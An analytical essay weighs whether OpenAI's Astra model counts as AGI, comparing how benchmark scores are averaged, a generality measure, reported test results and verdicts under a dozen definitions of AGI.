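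Fourati also argues that his figure is realistic because it is close to the roughly 18 per cent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. But the two percentages measure different things and could be close by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That score does not show that Astra's memory is nearly as good as its reasoning.

The geometric mean, the stricter average, better shows which improvement would matter most. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent on memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60 per cent, while the geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54 per cent.

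### When a strength should make up for a weakness

The right average depends on whether the work needs the abilities separately or together. Suppose an assistant has a 95 per cent chance of finding the right flights, a 95 per cent chance of comparing their prices correctly, and a 20 per cent chance of remembering the dates a client mentioned last week. If these are three separate errands, it will complete 70 per cent of them on average, which is the arithmetic mean. If a booking needs all three and the errors are independent, the chance of success is

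$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.18$$

This is the geometric mean, 57 per cent, multiplied by itself three times. A customer who wants completed bookings benefits very little from the assistant's skill with prices.

An AI's strength in one ability should make up for a weakness in another when the tasks are separate or the user can choose which ones to give it, but not when most tasks depend on the weak ability.

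But a geometric mean across all ten domains could put someone who was born deaf near the bottom of the scale, because she may score close to zero for auditory processing, even though she is plainly as generally intelligent as anyone else. An arithmetic mean would lower her score by at most 10 points. Fourati is right that some failures should be decisive, but that doesn't mean a failure in any of the ten domains should be.

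The British driving test uses a better method. A candidate can make up to 15 minor mistakes, but one serious mistake means failure, however well the rest of the drive went. Someone judging whether a system is AGI could similarly require a minimum score in each of the few abilities that most tasks depend on, such as reasoning and learning, and average the scores for the rest. People could still dispute the minimums, but they would be explicit.

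A system may also be able to work around a weakness. The assistant in the example would do much better if it wrote the dates down. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says it is "quite amazing" how far models have got by keeping notes, and he treats whether memories are stored in a model's parameters as a detail. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session.

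Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to avoid this kind of workaround because they want to know whether a system has the underlying ability. Someone with severe amnesia can use a notebook to keep appointments, but her memory is still impaired. An employer has more reason to test the system with its notes, since it will have them on the job. A judge could give the memory test with and without notes and publish both scores.

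### Measuring generality apart from capability

Both averages mix up how much a system can do with how evenly its abilities are spread. In 2021, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately. They rank tasks by difficulty, $h$, and record the share of tasks the system solves at each level, $\psi(h)$. Its capability is the total area under that curve:

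$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

Generality depends on how sharply the curve drops. A perfectly general system would solve every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The *spread*, $S$, measures how far the curve departs from that pattern, and generality, $\Gamma$, is its inverse:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Three invented systems show how the measures can come apart:

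| System | Share of tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | All up to level 4, half between levels 4 and 6, none above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist | Half at every level up to 10, none above | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Stronger specialist | Half at every level up to 20, none above | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The specialists might solve every problem in half of the subjects and none in the others. The first specialist is as capable as the generalist but only a fifth as general. Improving the specialist at its own subjects doubles its capability and halves its generality.

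A judge needs a measure of capability as well as the generality score, because a system that solves all the easiest problems and nothing else has a very small spread and would count as extremely general. Morris and colleagues similarly require both breadth and performance.

It is harder to find one scale of difficulty for every task. Folding a shirt is easy for people and hard for robots, while multiplying ten-digit numbers is the reverse. On a scale based on human difficulty, a model that solves research mathematics but fails at simple office work would have a large spread and low generality. Astra may fit that description, but nobody seems to have placed its results on such a scale, so its generality in this sense is unknown.

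### Astra at work

Astra's results vary much more in other kinds of work than in the games. The table uses OpenAI's published figures, including the best result OpenAI lists for any of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Test | What it involves | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
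| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | Combined score on several tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

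Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, a workflow test, but its combined score on the Artificial Analysis index hardly changed. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found declines in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. Astra also fell in the company's ranking on GDPval-AA v2, which covers work from 44 occupations. Progress towards OpenAI's definition of AGI therefore appears rapid or almost absent depending on whether one looks only at AutomationBench or only at the index.

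OpenAI labels the OSWorld figure a partial score on a set of tasks that work without the internet, so it probably includes credit for unfinished tasks. It shouldn't be read as the share of tasks that Astra completed. None of the tests in the table comes with a score for professionals, either.

OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. This is legitimate if everyone knows about it, but a customer who uses one setting for everything may get worse results. According to Live Science, an early draft of the announcement gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.9. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. But these two figures match ARC Prize's results for the "max" and "high" reasoning settings, so in this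 case OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. Reuel and Hardy also noted that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then changed it back.

### Achievements that belong to other systems

A judge also has to check which system produced a result. Within days of the claims that AGI had arrived, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check, which is useful but a different achievement from finding the proof. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny when the report came out.

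Astra has mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, mathematicians could show only that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. It is unclear from this how much people contributed, but the result is still better evidence about Astra than a proof by another model.

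The version tested can also differ from the one on sale. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of building software exploits, when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. The version sold at launch refuses requests to build exploits. The two versions may have the same underlying ability, but a company that bought Astra at launch to build exploits could not have used it for this work.

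The claim that "AI" can now do everything a person can may combine the abilities of several models. If one model proves theorems, another drives cars and a third predicts protein structures, it doesn't follow that any of them is general. An organisation could combine them into one system that chooses a model for each job, and that system might qualify as general. But testers would have to evaluate the combined system, including how often it chooses the wrong model.

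### The claims of September 2026

Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, although OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. The only evidence he gave was the model itself.

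Brockman was less definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI was "into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He called AGI a "blurry thing" because people define it differently. At the launch, he told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI.

The AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, says that neither man specified a definition or test. The Next Web reports that Brockman meant systems generally smarter than humans. It attributes this wording to OpenAI's charter, but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Neither definition includes a score that would confirm or refute his claim.

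The society therefore assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass as a person in conversation, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, and tests of whether a machine could complete a university degree or do ordinary jobs. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is an AGI. It separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. This avoids treating an untested ability as a missing one. For example, Astra hasn't failed at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen if nobody has connected it to a robot to try.

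The research firm Forrester looked at much the same model and reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Diario TI reports that Forrester's analysts judged Astra by its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. They acknowledged that its learning lasts only for a session, its collaboration is unreliable, and it needs close supervision. Forrester and the AGI Society seem to disagree less about what Astra can do than about how much evidence and reliability the AGI label requires.

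### Whether learning has to last

Demis Hassabis thinks some essential abilities are still missing. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he listed them in an April 2026 interview as continual learning, memory, better reasoning and consistency. In October, a month after Astra's release, he predicted AGI within two to three years, which implies he didn't think it had arrived. In December 2025, he had estimated five to ten years.

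Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience while people use it. A new accounts clerk who is told once that a supplier invoices in dollars will usually remember it the next month. A model whose parameters stay fixed has to retrieve the correction from its notes, which it may fail to do.

Brockman thinks only the behaviour matters, which fits Morris and colleagues' principle that a definition should ignore how a machine works. That seems right, but it would still take results to show that notes are good enough.

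A tester could check Hassabis's objection by giving the model and several new clerks the same month of work, with the same corrections, and counting how often each repeats a mistake. The last week should include new cases where an earlier correction applies, such as a second supplier that invoices in dollars. If the model did as well as the clerks, the objection would be much weaker, at least for office work. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Astra.

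Consistency is easier to check. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal test, the rates were 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests clearly count different things, and neither test measures the chance that an ordinary answer is false, but both show that Astra is much improved and that hallucination remains a problem.

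### Setting the bar at the human level

Some philosophers and scientists argue that human-level AI arrived before Astra. In a comment in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, said that we should judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence of what they can do. Erika Johnson, in an article for the university, describes their three tiers:

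| Tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They say leading language models have already reached the first two. They don't require the third, because most people couldn't meet it and nobody doubts that those people are generally intelligent.

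That last point is persuasive. The argument's weakness is that the same result can support different conclusions about a person and a machine. A student who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember yesterday's lesson, but GPT-5's uneven scores show that we can't assume the same of a machine. Developers also optimised these models to predict human writing, so a fluent answer may be weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Chen and colleagues could reply that they rely on many kinds of evidence, which would be a good answer if that evidence covered the abilities that models are known to lack.

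Gary Marcus uses a much stricter standard. In 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. These include following the plot of a new film, quickly learning almost any new video game, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI.

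After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that he'd like to see whether it could make progress on any of the tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes him as adding that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof are relevant to two of the tasks but complete neither. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much smaller than most commercial video games, and work on one proof doesn't show that Astra could handle any proof a mathematician might choose.

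Forrester rightly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Almost nobody can write a prize-winning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-quality discovery, so a typical educated adult would fail those three tasks and could pass at most seven of the ten. Failing them doesn't show that a machine is below the human level, just as failing to notice distant analogies unprompted doesn't. Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which explicitly requires the abilities of one educated person.

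Another dispute is whether AGI requires physical and social abilities. Melanie Mitchell pointed out that definitions of AGI have narrowed to work done at a computer. Under the older meaning, a language model without a body fails immediately. That would be a harsh standard by itself, because being unable to fold a shirt doesn't make a paralysed person less intelligent. She may still know how to fold it, and could tell someone else when they were doing it wrong. A fair test might be whether a model can guide a person through an unfamiliar repair while watching through a camera.

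Social ability is harder to set aside, since most jobs involve other people. A manager, for example, has to notice when a colleague agrees to a plan but dislikes it. OpenAI's launch results contain no test of this. They include several tests of whether Astra respects the limits of its task, but a system can do that and still misread the people it works with.

### Verdicts on Astra

Astra isn't narrow by any ordinary standard, because the same model writes code, operates office software and learns unfamiliar games. It is superhuman at some tasks compared with a typical person, and its work with mathematicians on gaps between primes went beyond the previous human record. Whether it is general at the human level depends on the definition, as the table shows. These verdicts apply only to Astra, and verdicts on later models such as GPT-6.2 would require separate evidence.

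| Definition or standard | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues, Level 1) | It handles a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as an unskilled person | Passes |
| Competent AGI (Level 2) | There is no agreed set of tasks with scores from skilled adults | Undecided |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can compute the exact value, and the measure has no threshold for AGI | Undecided |
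| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | It needs few actions to learn new games, but nobody has measured its priors | Undecided |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | It adapts during a session and can keep notes, but its parameters stay fixed | Undecided |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | It made large gains on office workflows but fell in a ranking across 44 occupations, and there is no comparison with workers | Undecided; fails if physical work counts in full and makes up most of the total |
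| A well-educated adult's abilities in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | They have published no scores for it | Undecided |
| Balanced ability across the same domains (Fourati) | The same scores are missing, and a very low one for memory could decide the result | Undecided |
| Generality apart from capability (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Its results aren't on a common scale of difficulty | Undecided |
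| Turing-test and expert levels (Chen and colleagues) | They say that earlier models had already reached both | Passes |
| Eight of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks | It has relevant results on two, but no demonstrated success at eight | Fails so far |
| Continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency (Hassabis) | It reasons well in many tests, but its results are uneven and its lasting memory depends on notes | Fails, unless notes prove as good as lasting learning |
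| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | It falls well short of full marks on office work that teams of professionals do routinely | Fails |
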